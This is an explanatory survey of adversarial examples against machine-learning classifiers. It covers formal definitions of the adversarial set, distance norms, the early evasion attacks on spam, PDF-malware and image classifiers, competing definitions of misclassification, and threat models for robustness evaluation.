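# The set of adversarial inputs to a classifier: formal definitions, attacks and robustness evaluation

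## Classifiers, decision boundaries and the first adversarial examples

An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is an input that an attacker has chosen or altered so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, the attacker changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, but the classifier names a different object. Similar attacks work on spam filters, malware detectors and speech recognition. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes them all as evasion attacks, which target a model after training, unlike poisoning attacks, which interfere with the training.

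A single input can have many adversarial inputs around it. Attackers try to find one, and defenders want to show that there are none. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) explored this set by computing how each output of a neural network responds to each input feature.

### From an input to a label

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, called the feature vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns one of a fixed number of classes. For a grey-scale image, each feature is the brightness of one pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A 28 × 28 image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is therefore a point in 784-dimensional space. For a PDF file, the features might be counts of the keywords in it.

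A neural network gets from x to a label in three steps, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out in a notation close to the one here. The layers of the network first compute one raw score for each of the m classes. These scores, z₁ to zₘ, are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1:

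pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

Finally, the classifier outputs the class with the largest probability. With three classes and logits (2, 1, 0), the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is class 1. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the class with the largest logit always has the largest probability.

A classifier assigns a label to every possible input, including images that look like nothing recognizable. With 256 grey levels per pixel, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible 28 × 28 images, of which MNIST contains 70,000. An ordinary digit classifier also labels all the others "0" to "9", because it has no "none of these" output. The points that share a label form that label's decision region, and the regions meet at the decision boundary, where the two highest logits are equal. The boundary is flat for a linear classifier with two classes, but it can have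 a far more complicated shape for a deep network.

A second function, c, gives the true label of each input, and the classifier is trained on examples to approximate c. The classifier makes an error wherever the two functions differ. Training does little to prevent errors in regions of the input space that contain no training examples, and an attacker can choose inputs from those regions.

### Loss and gradient

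The loss is a single number that measures how badly the classifier does on an input x whose correct label is y. The usual choice for classification is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class:

L(x, y) = −log p_y(x)

In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if class 1 is correct and 2.41 if class 3 is. The loss only partly determines whether the predicted label is right. With ten classes, the label must be wrong if the loss is above log 10 (about 2.30), because the correct class then has a probability below one tenth and some other class must have a higher one. The label must be right if the loss is below log 2 (about 0.69). Between these two values, it can be right or wrong.

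The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is the list of its slopes, one for each feature:

∇L = (∂L/∂x₁, …, ∂L/∂xₙ)

If the slope for some pixel is 5, then brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.05. The gradient consists of the slopes for all the pixels and points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest. It is accurate only near x, because the slopes change over a longer step. Where the function is flat, the slopes are zero and give no direction.

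Training uses gradients too. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, compare the two uses. In training, the developer holds the data fixed and adjusts the network's parameters (its internal weights) to reduce the loss. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input, within some set of permitted changes, to increase the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradients in both cases, so anyone who can train a network already has most of what they need for the attack.

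### The size of a change

Most definitions of an adversarial input require it to lie close to the starting input, so they need a measure of distance. Write δ = x′ − x for the change from x to x′. Four measures are in common use:

- ℓ0 counts the features that change at all.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute sizes of the changes.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
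- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one feature.

For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) they give

‖δ‖₀ = 2

‖δ‖₁ = 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7

‖δ‖₂ = √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5

‖δ‖∞ = 0.4

(Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm, since doubling a change leaves the count where it was. The field calls it one anyway.)

The measures can disagree about which of two changes is the smaller, as two changes to a 784-pixel image show:

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
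|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel shifts by 0.1 | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The second change is one-tenth the size of the first under ℓ∞ but larger under the other three measures. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which measure is best and note that none matches human perception perfectly. The choice matters in practice because a classifier that withstands ℓ∞ attacks may still be fooled by attacks that use other norms. For this reason, *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) tests ballot-reading classifiers against six attacks built on different norms.

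### Two searches from 2013

People were deliberately fooling classifiers well before deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the research to 2004, when two groups showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping it readable. The attacks first changed the words with the largest weights in the filter. Nonlinear classifiers don't assign each feature a single weight, and for a time some researchers thought they were safer. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector.

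Biggio and Roli recall that this result prompted the obvious question of what would happen if someone designed the attack for a nonlinear classifier. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, had the answer the same year, with Šrndić and Laskov among the co-authors. Their classifier has two classes and computes a single score g(x), which is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones, so the decision boundary lies where g(x) = 0. The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and solves

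minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d is a distance and d_max the most the attacker may change. Just crossing the boundary would count as a success, but the defender could undo it by moving the threshold a little. The attacker therefore pushes the score as low as the limit allows.

The search takes small steps against the gradient of g. If a step goes beyond the permitted distance, the attacker moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region. The search stops once the score hardly falls. Biggio and colleagues noticed that the search could end in a region with no training data, where g can take almost any value, so they added an optional "mimicry" term that draws it towards known legitimate examples.

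The attack's first target was a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier misclassified a 3 as a 7 after changes that produced an image that only weakly resembled a 7. When the attack included the mimicry term, the altered image looked like a blend of the two digits.

The PDF experiment was closer to real use. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, while adding one is easy, so the attacker could only raise keyword counts. Adding five to ten keywords nearly always got a malicious file past a linear classifier. The gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, so the attack raised the count of the most heavily weighted keyword to its cap, then moved to the next. An attacker who could not see the classifier did almost as well by training a copy on 100 files and attacking the copy.

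Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because g was almost flat around many malicious files, which left the search with no slope to follow. The mimicry term gave the search a direction, and the attack then got many more files past the networks, so the earlier search had missed adversarial inputs that already existed.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reached the subject from elsewhere. By Biggio and Roli's account they wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, and so they looked for the smallest change that would alter an image's label. They expected to see the object or its background change visibly. The changes they found were almost imperceptible. In symbols, they looked for a change r that solves

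minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where f(x) is the label the network outputs, l is a wrong label of the attacker's choice, and the last condition keeps every pixel within its valid range. A label jumps from one value to another at the boundary and has no useful slope, which makes the first condition awkward for a gradient method. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a loss. In Carlini and Wagner's restatement the problem becomes

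minimise a·‖r‖₂² + L(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The loss is now low when the network favours l. A larger weight a gives more priority to keeping the change small and less to reaching l. The attacker solves the problem for many values of a, using a gradient-based optimiser called L-BFGS, and keeps the smallest change that still produces l. For a deep network this gives only an approximate answer, so a smaller change may exist.

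Szegedy and colleagues' method altered pictures of different things, including a vehicle, so that a leading network labelled them "ostrich". They also compared their changes with random noise on MNIST. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced its accuracy to 0%. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size, and a general weakness to noise cannot explain the result. Other networks, including ones with a different design or different training data, also misclassified many of the altered images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that linear classifiers have the same problem, so depth is not the cause.

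Biggio and colleagues limited the size of the change and looked for the most confident error within that limit. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that caused an error. Biggio and Roli think the second approach led to the misconception that an adversarial example ought to be a minimal change. The size of the smallest change is a good measure of how sensitive a classifier is. But an attacker who may change ten keywords has no reason to stop at six, so Biggio and Roli prefer the first approach for judging security. That seems right for malware, where the attacker gains nothing by making a smaller change, but it is less clear for images that have to pass human inspection.

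### The general form of the adversarial set

Both searches fit one definition. Let P(x) be the perturbation set, which contains every input that the attacker may reach from x. The adversarial set of x is

A(x) = { x′ ∈ P(x) : the classifier's label for x′ is wrong }

So a member has to be (a) allowed and (b) wrong. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) writes out a common special case, in which y is the true label of x and ε is the budget, the largest change allowed:

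A(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y }

The definition in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) has the same two parts, with the distance left open.

Szegedy and colleagues were in effect searching for the misclassified point nearest to x. If that point lies at distance r, the adversarial set is empty for every budget below r and nonempty for every budget above r. Biggio and colleagues searched within the budget for the point that the classifier misclassifies most confidently. Each search returns one point at a time and can fail even when the adversarial set is nonempty, as happened in the first attempts on neural networks.

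Definitions differ in how they specify the two conditions. "Allowed" often means within a ball of radius ε in one norm, but it can be much more specific. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) limits the average change per pixel to 4/255, gives each pixel its own cap and keeps the result within the valid range. The PDF attack permitted only additions. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2013 paper on deep networks and says he coined the term "adversarial examples", does not require closeness. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), he writes that the field has no standard definition and that an adversarial example need not start from a clean image.

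Definitions also differ on what counts as a wrong output. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs one chosen label. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires that the classifier label x correctly and that x′ have the same true class as x. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three labels commonly compared with the classifier's output at x′: the classifier's own label for x, the true label of x and the true label of x′.

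## Which label the prediction is compared with

Whether the classifier's output for an altered input x′ counts as wrong depends on the label it is compared with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, gave each of the three choices a name:

- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier gets the altered input wrong.
- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier labels the altered input differently from the starting input.
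- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). Here x′ is a damaged copy of x, and the classifier fails to recover the original's true label.

### Risk and distance

Diochnos and colleagues attach two numbers to each definition. The adversarial risk at radius r is the probability that a randomly drawn input x has at least one adversarial input within distance r:

Risk_ER(r) = Pr[ some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r has f(x′) ≠ c(x′) ]

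Risk_PC(r) = Pr[ some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r has f(x′) ≠ f(x) ]

Risk_CI(r) = Pr[ some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r has f(x′) ≠ c(x) ]

When r = 0, the only candidate is x itself, so the error-region and corrupted-instance risks equal the ordinary error rate, and the prediction-change risk is zero.

The other number, which they call robustness, is the average distance from x to its nearest adversarial input:

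Rob_ER = E[ inf { d(x, x′) : f(x′) ≠ c(x′) } ]

Rob_PC = E[ inf { d(x, x′) : f(x′) ≠ f(x) } ]

Rob_CI = E[ inf { d(x, x′) : f(x′) ≠ c(x) } ]

("inf" is the smallest distance or, if there is no smallest, the limit that the distances approach.) Both numbers concern whether adversarial inputs exist, though an attacker with limited computing power may be unable to find them.

### A threshold example

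Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1 and there are two classes, 0 and 1. The classifier outputs 1 for inputs of at least 0.5, but the true label is 1 only for inputs of at least 0.6, so the error region is [0.5, 0.6). The attacker starts at x = 0.55 and can change it by up to 0.2, so the perturbation set is [0.35, 0.75]. At x = 0.55, the classifier outputs 1 and the true label is 0.

Under the error-region definition, the adversarial set is [0.5, 0.6), the part of the perturbation set where the classifier is wrong. Under prediction change, the attacker needs an output of 0, so the set is [0.35, 0.5). The true label is also 0 at all of these points, so every successful attack moves the input to a point that the classifier labels correctly. Under the corrupted-instance definition, any output of 1 counts as an error because the starting point's true label is 0. The set is therefore [0.5, 0.75],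 although the classifier is correct from 0.6 upwards.

The differences persist in averages over many starting inputs. If every starting input between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the formulas give:

| Definition | Adversarial set at 0.55, radius 0.2 | Risk at radius 0.05 | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error region | [0.5, 0.6) | 0.20 | 0.205 |
| Prediction change | [0.35, 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.250 |
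| Corrupted instance | [0.5, 0.75] | 0.15 | 0.245 |

The error-region risk is 0.20 because every starting point between 0.45 and 0.65 lies within 0.05 of the error region. The prediction can change only for starting points within 0.05 of the classifier's threshold, from 0.45 to 0.55. The corrupted-instance risk counts starting points from 0.45 to 0.6, which have true label 0 and either already have an output of 1 or can reach one. Starting points above 0.6 don't count because they would have to move below 0.5, which is more than 0.05 away.

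### When the definitions agree

The three adversarial sets coincide under two conditions:

1. The classifier gets the starting input right: f(x) = c(x).
2. No allowed change alters the true label: c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in P(x).

If both conditions hold, then c(x′) = c(x) = f(x) for every allowed x′, so all three definitions compare f(x′) with the same label. Condition 1 alone makes the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions agree, and condition 2 alone makes the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree. In the threshold example, the starting point 0.55 violates both conditions. A starting point of 0.3 with radius 0.25 satisfies both, and all three definitions then give the set [0.5, 0.55].

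The same reasoning bounds the differences between the risks when the conditions hold for most inputs but not all. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks differ by at most the ordinary error rate. The corrupted-instance and error-region risks differ by at most the share of inputs whose true label changes somewhere within the radius. Average distances are defined without a radius, so they agree only if the true label stays constant out to the nearest adversarial input.

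Diochnos and colleagues call condition 2 "truth proximity". Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, argue that both conditions nearly hold for accurate classifiers and small changes, so the definitions are almost equivalent in practice. That seems right for changes that nobody can see. But whether condition 2 holds depends on the task and the budget, not on the classifier's accuracy.

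### Monotone conjunctions

Diochnos and colleagues found that the definitions can diverge widely even for a classifier that is almost never wrong. Their inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and the distance between two strings is the number of bits that differ. The true label is 1 when every bit on a certain list is 1, and 0 otherwise. Such a rule is a monotone conjunction ("monotone" because it never requires a bit to be 0). The classifier is also a monotone conjunction, but it may have a different list. Write |c| and |f| for the lengths of the two lists. For prediction change, the average distance is exactly

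Rob_PC = |f|/2 + 2^(−|f|)

On average, half the bits on the classifier's list are 0, and the attacker has to set them all to 1 to turn an output of 0 into a 1. The small extra term covers the rare strings in which every listed bit is already 1, where switching off a single bit is enough. For the corrupted-instance definition, the distance also grows with the classifier's list:

|f|/4 < Rob_CI < |f| + 1/2

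For the error region, the shorter of the two lists matters:

min(|f|, |c|)/16 ≤ Rob_ER ≤ 1 + min(|f|, |c|)

This holds whenever the two conjunctions differ. The attacker only has to make one output 1 while the other outputs 0, and satisfying the shorter one takes fewer changes. If the conjunctions are identical, no input is misclassified, so Rob_ER is infinite.

The experiments used strings of 100 bits and tested 30 lengths for the true list, with 500 runs for each. One learning algorithm, FIND-S, starts with all 100 bits on its list and removes a bit whenever a training example with the true label 1 has a 0 in that position. If the true list has 20 bits, only about one string in a million has the true label 1. The 7,232 training examples almost never include one, so the classifier keeps all 100 bits. It then outputs 0 for practically every string, which is almost always the correct label.

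This classifier has a robustness of about 50 bits under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but only about 10 under the error-region definition. The lower figure describes a real weakness, because an attacker who switches on the ten or so missing bits of the true list produces a string whose true label is 1, but the classifier still outputs 0.

The gap depends on the learner. A second algorithm, the Swapping Algorithm, kept at most eight bits on its list in these experiments. Its list was therefore shorter than any true list of more than eight bits, and the three measures almost coincided for true lists of 20 bits or more. When the true list had eight bits or fewer, both algorithms found it exactly, so error-region robustness was infinite, whereas the prediction-change formula gives about 4 bits for a list of eight.

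### When the true label changes and the prediction does not

Switching on the ten missing bits changes the true label and leaves the prediction as it was. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, study such inputs as "invariance-based" adversarial examples. In the better-known kind, the prediction changes and the true label does not. If the classifier gets the starting input right, the possible outcomes are:

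| True label | Prediction | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | no | no | no |
| Same | Changes | yes | yes | yes |
| Changes | Same | yes | no | no |
| Changes | Changes to the new true label | no | yes | yes |
| Changes | Changes to some other wrong label | yes | yes | yes |

Only the error-region definition includes the invariance-based case in the third row. In the fourth row, the classifier is right, but the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions both count its answer as an error.

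Jacobsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that outputs the same label for every input. No attacker can change its prediction, so its prediction-change risk is zero at every radius. With ten equally common classes, it is wrong on 90% of inputs, so its corrupted-instance risk is 90% at every radius. Its error-region risk rises to 100% once the attacker can always reach an input from another class.

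They also show that a nearly perfect classifier can have both weaknesses. The task is to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier measures each point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates, and it still gets almost every test point right. An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere, shifting its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier assigns it to the inner sphere. An attacker can also start with a point on the inner sphere and add length in the ignored coordinates until the point lies on the outer sphere. The prediction stays the same, so it is now wrong. A test that checks only for changed predictions would miss this second error.

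Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why training for robustness can make this worse. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true class. If a classifier gives x and every input within some budget of it the same label, and that budget is larger than ε*(x), it must get some input of another class wrong. A smaller budget avoids this problem, but there may be inputs further away that still belong to the same class as x, and training within the smaller budget does not protect them.

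A measure of distance would remove the conflict if it always placed inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could then give any input the label of its nearest labelled example.

An experiment on MNIST digits tested the argument by finding the nearest training image of a different class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moving the original image towards it within the budget. Human volunteers supplied the true labels of the altered images. The table below covers changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. Its first two rows include only the images that the volunteers placed in a new class, and the last two include every altered image.

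| Classifier | Altered images | Agreement with volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | Automatic, new class only | 51% |
| Binary-ABS, a defended model | Automatic, new class only | 8% |
| Model with a proof of robustness | Automatic, all 100 | 63% |
| Model with a proof of robustness | Made by hand, all 50 | 12% |

Binary-ABS had a measured robust accuracy of 60% at this budget. The model by Zhang and colleagues came with a proof that it keeps the correct label on at least 87% of test images under any change of this size. It kept the original label on 96% of the automatically altered images, but the volunteers no longer read many of them as the original digit. The proof is valid, but it concerns corrupted-instance errors, which are a poor guide to real errors at this budget.

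A budget of 0.4 is very large, since 0.5 would let an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey. These results therefore don't discredit robustness figures at much smaller budgets. But even MNIST models trained against changes of less than 0.1 did worse than the undefended network on the invariance-based images, so the problem isn't specific to one large budget. There is less evidence for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16/255 per pixel that makes a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. Cat and shower curtain are both valid ImageNet classes.

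### The case for each definition

The error-region definition is the best justified in principle, because under it a classifier that always matches the true label has no adversarial inputs. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) choose it for this reason in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. They want the attacker to succeed only by making the classifier disagree with the true label. Diochnos and colleagues also adopt it, and prove limits on the robustness of every classifier when the inputs are uniformly random bits.

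The corrupted-instance definition can give absurd rankings when small changes alter the truth. Gourdeau's later thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), works this out for conjunctions. Suppose that the true list has k bits and the attacker may flip one. A classifier identical to the truth has a corrupted-instance risk of at least

(k + 1)/2^k

because one flip changes the label of any string with at most one 0 among the k bits. For k = 3 the risk is 1/2. A classifier that always outputs 0 has a risk of only 1/8, the share of strings whose true label is 1. Parity functions, which depend on whether the number of 1s in a chosen set of positions is odd or even, are worse still. Flipping any of those bits changes the true label, so the perfect classifier has a risk of 1 and a constant one has a risk of 1/2.

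The drawback of the error-region definition is that it requires knowing c(x′). A test set gives the true label of x but not those of the billions of altered images around it. Labeling them would be expensive, and Gourdeau and colleagues show that it can also be impossible to infer their labels from natural data. Suppose the first two bits of every natural input are equal, and the true label is either always the first bit or always the second. No amount of natural data can show which rule is true, and a classifier that copies the first bit makes no errors on natural inputs under either rule. But if the attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree, so any classifier the learner picks has an error-region risk of at least 1/2 under one of them.

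For some tasks, c(x′) can be determined automatically. Wang, Gao and Qi (2017), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, give the example of malicious PDFs, where running the altered file in a virtual machine can show whether it still does harm. Images have no such automatic test, so people have to judge the label.

Prediction change needs no true labels, so it is convenient for checking how stable a classifier is around a single input. Most of the attack formulations that Wang and colleagues reviewed compare f(x′) with f(x), and they put Papernot and colleagues' 2015 attack in this group. They argue that earlier work assumed condition 2 without stating it, and they add c(x′) = c(x) to the definition. Prediction change is flawed as a score for a whole classifier because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* notes, a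 network that always makes the same incorrect prediction would pass.

### What evaluations use

Most evaluations of robust accuracy use the corrupted-instance definition. They take the label y that comes with the test input x and count an attack as successful if f(x′) ≠ y. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* makes this choice because the error-region definition is "typically not measurable". Two recent papers on evaluation, *SDM* (2026) and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), use the same comparison. If the test labels are correct, then

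robust accuracy at budget ε = 1 − Risk_CI(ε)

An input that the classifier gets wrong without any change automatically counts against it, because the allowed changes include making none. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, call x′ an adversarial example only if the classifier gets x right. They note that if the classifier gets x wrong and a neighbour right, x could equally be called the adversarial input of the neighbour. The choice of definition affects the count of successful attacks but not robust accuracy.

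The corrupted-instance score is a sensible default because it uses existing labels and equals the error-region score wherever condition 2 holds. Where the condition fails, the score can overstate or understate robustness, because it counts correctly recognising that an image now shows something else as an error and missing the change as a success. For this reason, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, describe robust accuracy as a measure of stability rather than correctness, and doubt that a perfect score is desirable under the usual norms.

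One remedy is a stricter definition. Diochnos and colleagues mention a "strong" version in which f(x′) must differ from both c(x) and c(x′). Muthukumar and colleagues require that x′ keep the true label of x and that the classifier get x′ wrong. Both versions exclude cases where the classifier labels a changed image correctly, but they also exclude the standard invariance-based case. Both still require knowing c(x′).

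The other remedy is to choose the perturbation set so that condition 2 holds. Muthukumar and colleagues apply several changes to a photograph of a rose hip, each of ℓ∞ size 240/255. Noise, blur and stronger colours leave it recognisable as a rose hip, but another change turns it into an image of a different class. No ℓ∞ budget can include the harmless changes and exclude the other one. The researchers therefore measure a change by how far it moves the image towards other classes, relative to the distance at which the true label would change. They estimate the directions towards other classes from training images. This measure allows large changes in harmless directions and only small ones in directions that alter the true label.

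## What the attacker may change, aims for and knows

A threat model specifies which inputs the attacker may submit, which outputs count as success, and what the attacker knows about the classifier. The first two determine the adversarial set, while the attacker's knowledge determines only which members of that set the attacker can find.

### Norm balls with a valid range

For images, the usual perturbation set is a norm ball (all points within a distance ε of x), restricted to valid pixel values:

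P(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ }

The restriction to [0, 1] matters most for ℓ1, as *Mind the box* (2021) points out. The paper uses an ℓ1 budget of 12, while the standard budgets are 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. An ℓ1 ball of radius 12 includes points at which a single feature has changed by 12, but a valid feature can change by at most 1, so an attacker must change at least 12 features to use the whole budget. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the restriction affects only features that start within 8/255 of 0 or 1.

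Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, treat the valid range and the distance limit as separate constraints, and add a third for the attacker's goal. This helps because some problems have only one of the first two. For example, a malware author must produce a program that runs, but does not have to keep it close to any particular starting program.

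### The smallest-change and fixed-budget problems

An attacker can fix the budget and look for an error within it, as Biggio and colleagues did, or look for the smallest change that causes an error, as Szegedy and colleagues did. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, write the two problems side by side:

maximise L(x′, y) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

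minimise d(x, x′) subject to max_{i≠y} zᵢ(x′) ≥ z_y(x′) and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The condition on the logits in the second problem means that some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. The smallest distance at which this happens is r(x). If a tie counts as an error, the adversarial set is empty for budgets below r(x) and nonempty for budgets at or above it, so knowing r(x) is enough to answer the fixed-budget question for every ε. If we can answer that question for every ε, we can also find r(x) by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses both conversions to plot accuracy against the budget.

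The same link holds for a whole test set. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) expresses the ideal robust accuracy as the share of inputs with r(x) > ε. If the classifier gets every unaltered input right, the remaining share is the adversarial frequency from *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016).

Suppose a classifier gets five images right, and their smallest harmful changes r(x) are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.09. At a budget ε of 0.03, an ideal attacker can fool it on the first two, so robust accuracy is 60%. At 0.06 it is 20%. Bastani and colleagues also define adversarial severity, which is the average of r(x) over the inputs with r(x) ≤ ε. At a budget of 0.03, the severity is 0.015. A second classifier that could be fooled on the same share of inputs but had a severity of 0.005 would be worse, because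 smaller changes would fool it on average.

The equivalence depends on the choice of loss. Suppose that class 1 is correct and the perturbation set contains two points, with these probabilities:

| Point | Probabilities | Cross-entropy loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.92 | Right |
| Second | 0.45, 0.55, 0.00 | 0.80 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first point and misses the error. The margin loss, which Liang and colleagues also describe, avoids this problem:

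m(x′) = max_{i≠y} zᵢ(x′) − z_y(x′)

It is positive when the predicted label is wrong and negative otherwise, so an adversarial input exists exactly when its maximum over the perturbation set is positive.

The equivalence also assumes exact solutions, which attacks on deep networks rarely find. Scionis and colleagues note that the size of a successful change is never smaller than r(x). An attack may also succeed at one budget and fail at a larger one, although every adversarial input within the smaller budget also lies within the larger one.

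In their 2015 paper, Papernot and colleagues stated the problem in the smallest-change form but evaluated their attack with a fixed budget. They counted an attempt as successful if it reached the target class before changing more than 14.5% of the pixels. Because the attack changed two pixels per step, the actual limit was 112 of the 784 pixels, or 14.29%.

### Wider perturbation sets

Real attackers rarely face a limit on a norm. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort perturbation sets by what the attacker's situation demands:

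| What the attacker may submit | Is there a starting input? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An input that people cannot distinguish from x | Yes | None found |
| Any input that keeps the content of x | Yes | A pirated boxing broadcast that has to evade a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks real to a person | No | A disguise against face recognition, with guards watching |
| Any input with a certain content or function | No | Spam, malware |
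| Any input at all | No | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The researchers looked for a real product or service that an attacker could threaten only by making inputs indistinguishable from the originals, and found no compelling case. People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture is cropped. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Yet more than fifty papers on defences had assumed that the attacker receives a random starting input and may change it only within a small norm ball.

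Later evidence from real attacks supports this. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, rather than solving an optimisation problem.

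Norms are also a poor measure of visibility. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting an image by one pixel is hard to notice but produces a large change in every ℓp norm for most images. Changes with the same budget can also differ greatly in how visible they are. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) studies attacks on models that process images and text. Ten participants each looked at 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. These rates show only relative visibility, because participants had to pick exactly half of the images.

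Small norm balls are still worth studying. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, agree that the security case for tiny changes is often overstated, but they point out that a worn sensor or a slight shift in the data shouldn't drastically change a model's output. A norm ball can also provide evidence about security. If it lies inside the set of inputs that a real attacker could submit, any adversarial input in the ball is a real threat. But even if the ball contains no adversarial inputs, the rest of the set may contain some.

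The last three rows of the table also affect what counts as an error. Without a starting input, only the error-region definition can be used. In that case, if the attacker may submit any input, the adversarial set is the entire error region.

### Changes that are impossible

For malware, P contains the programs that still do the intended harm. They all have the same true label, so the adversarial set consists of the ones the detector classifies as harmless. This set can include programs that look nothing like the original. Gilmer and colleagues note that malware writers already encrypt their payloads and randomise the code that decrypts them.

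Many small changes to a detector's features are impossible. Suppose a detector of malicious network traffic uses three features: the number of packets, the total number of bytes and the average packet size. The third feature is the second divided by the first. If a gradient attack raises only the average, it produces feature values that no traffic could have.

Vassilev and colleagues describe two ways to handle such dependencies. One method, FENCE, builds known relations between features into the gradient search. The other learns the constraints from data and moves each candidate to a point that satisfies them. Both research groups found that attacks designed for continuous data such as images often produced infeasible inputs when applied directly.

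An attacker who has found a feasible list of features must still write a program that has those features to carry out the attack. A claim that a malware detector is vulnerable is therefore much stronger if the researchers produced working files than if they only altered feature vectors.

### The 2015 human study

Evaluations based on a norm ball usually assume that no change within it alters the true label. Papernot and colleagues tested whether people still recognised their altered digits. They recruited 349 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them, for each image, whether it was a digit and, if so, which one.

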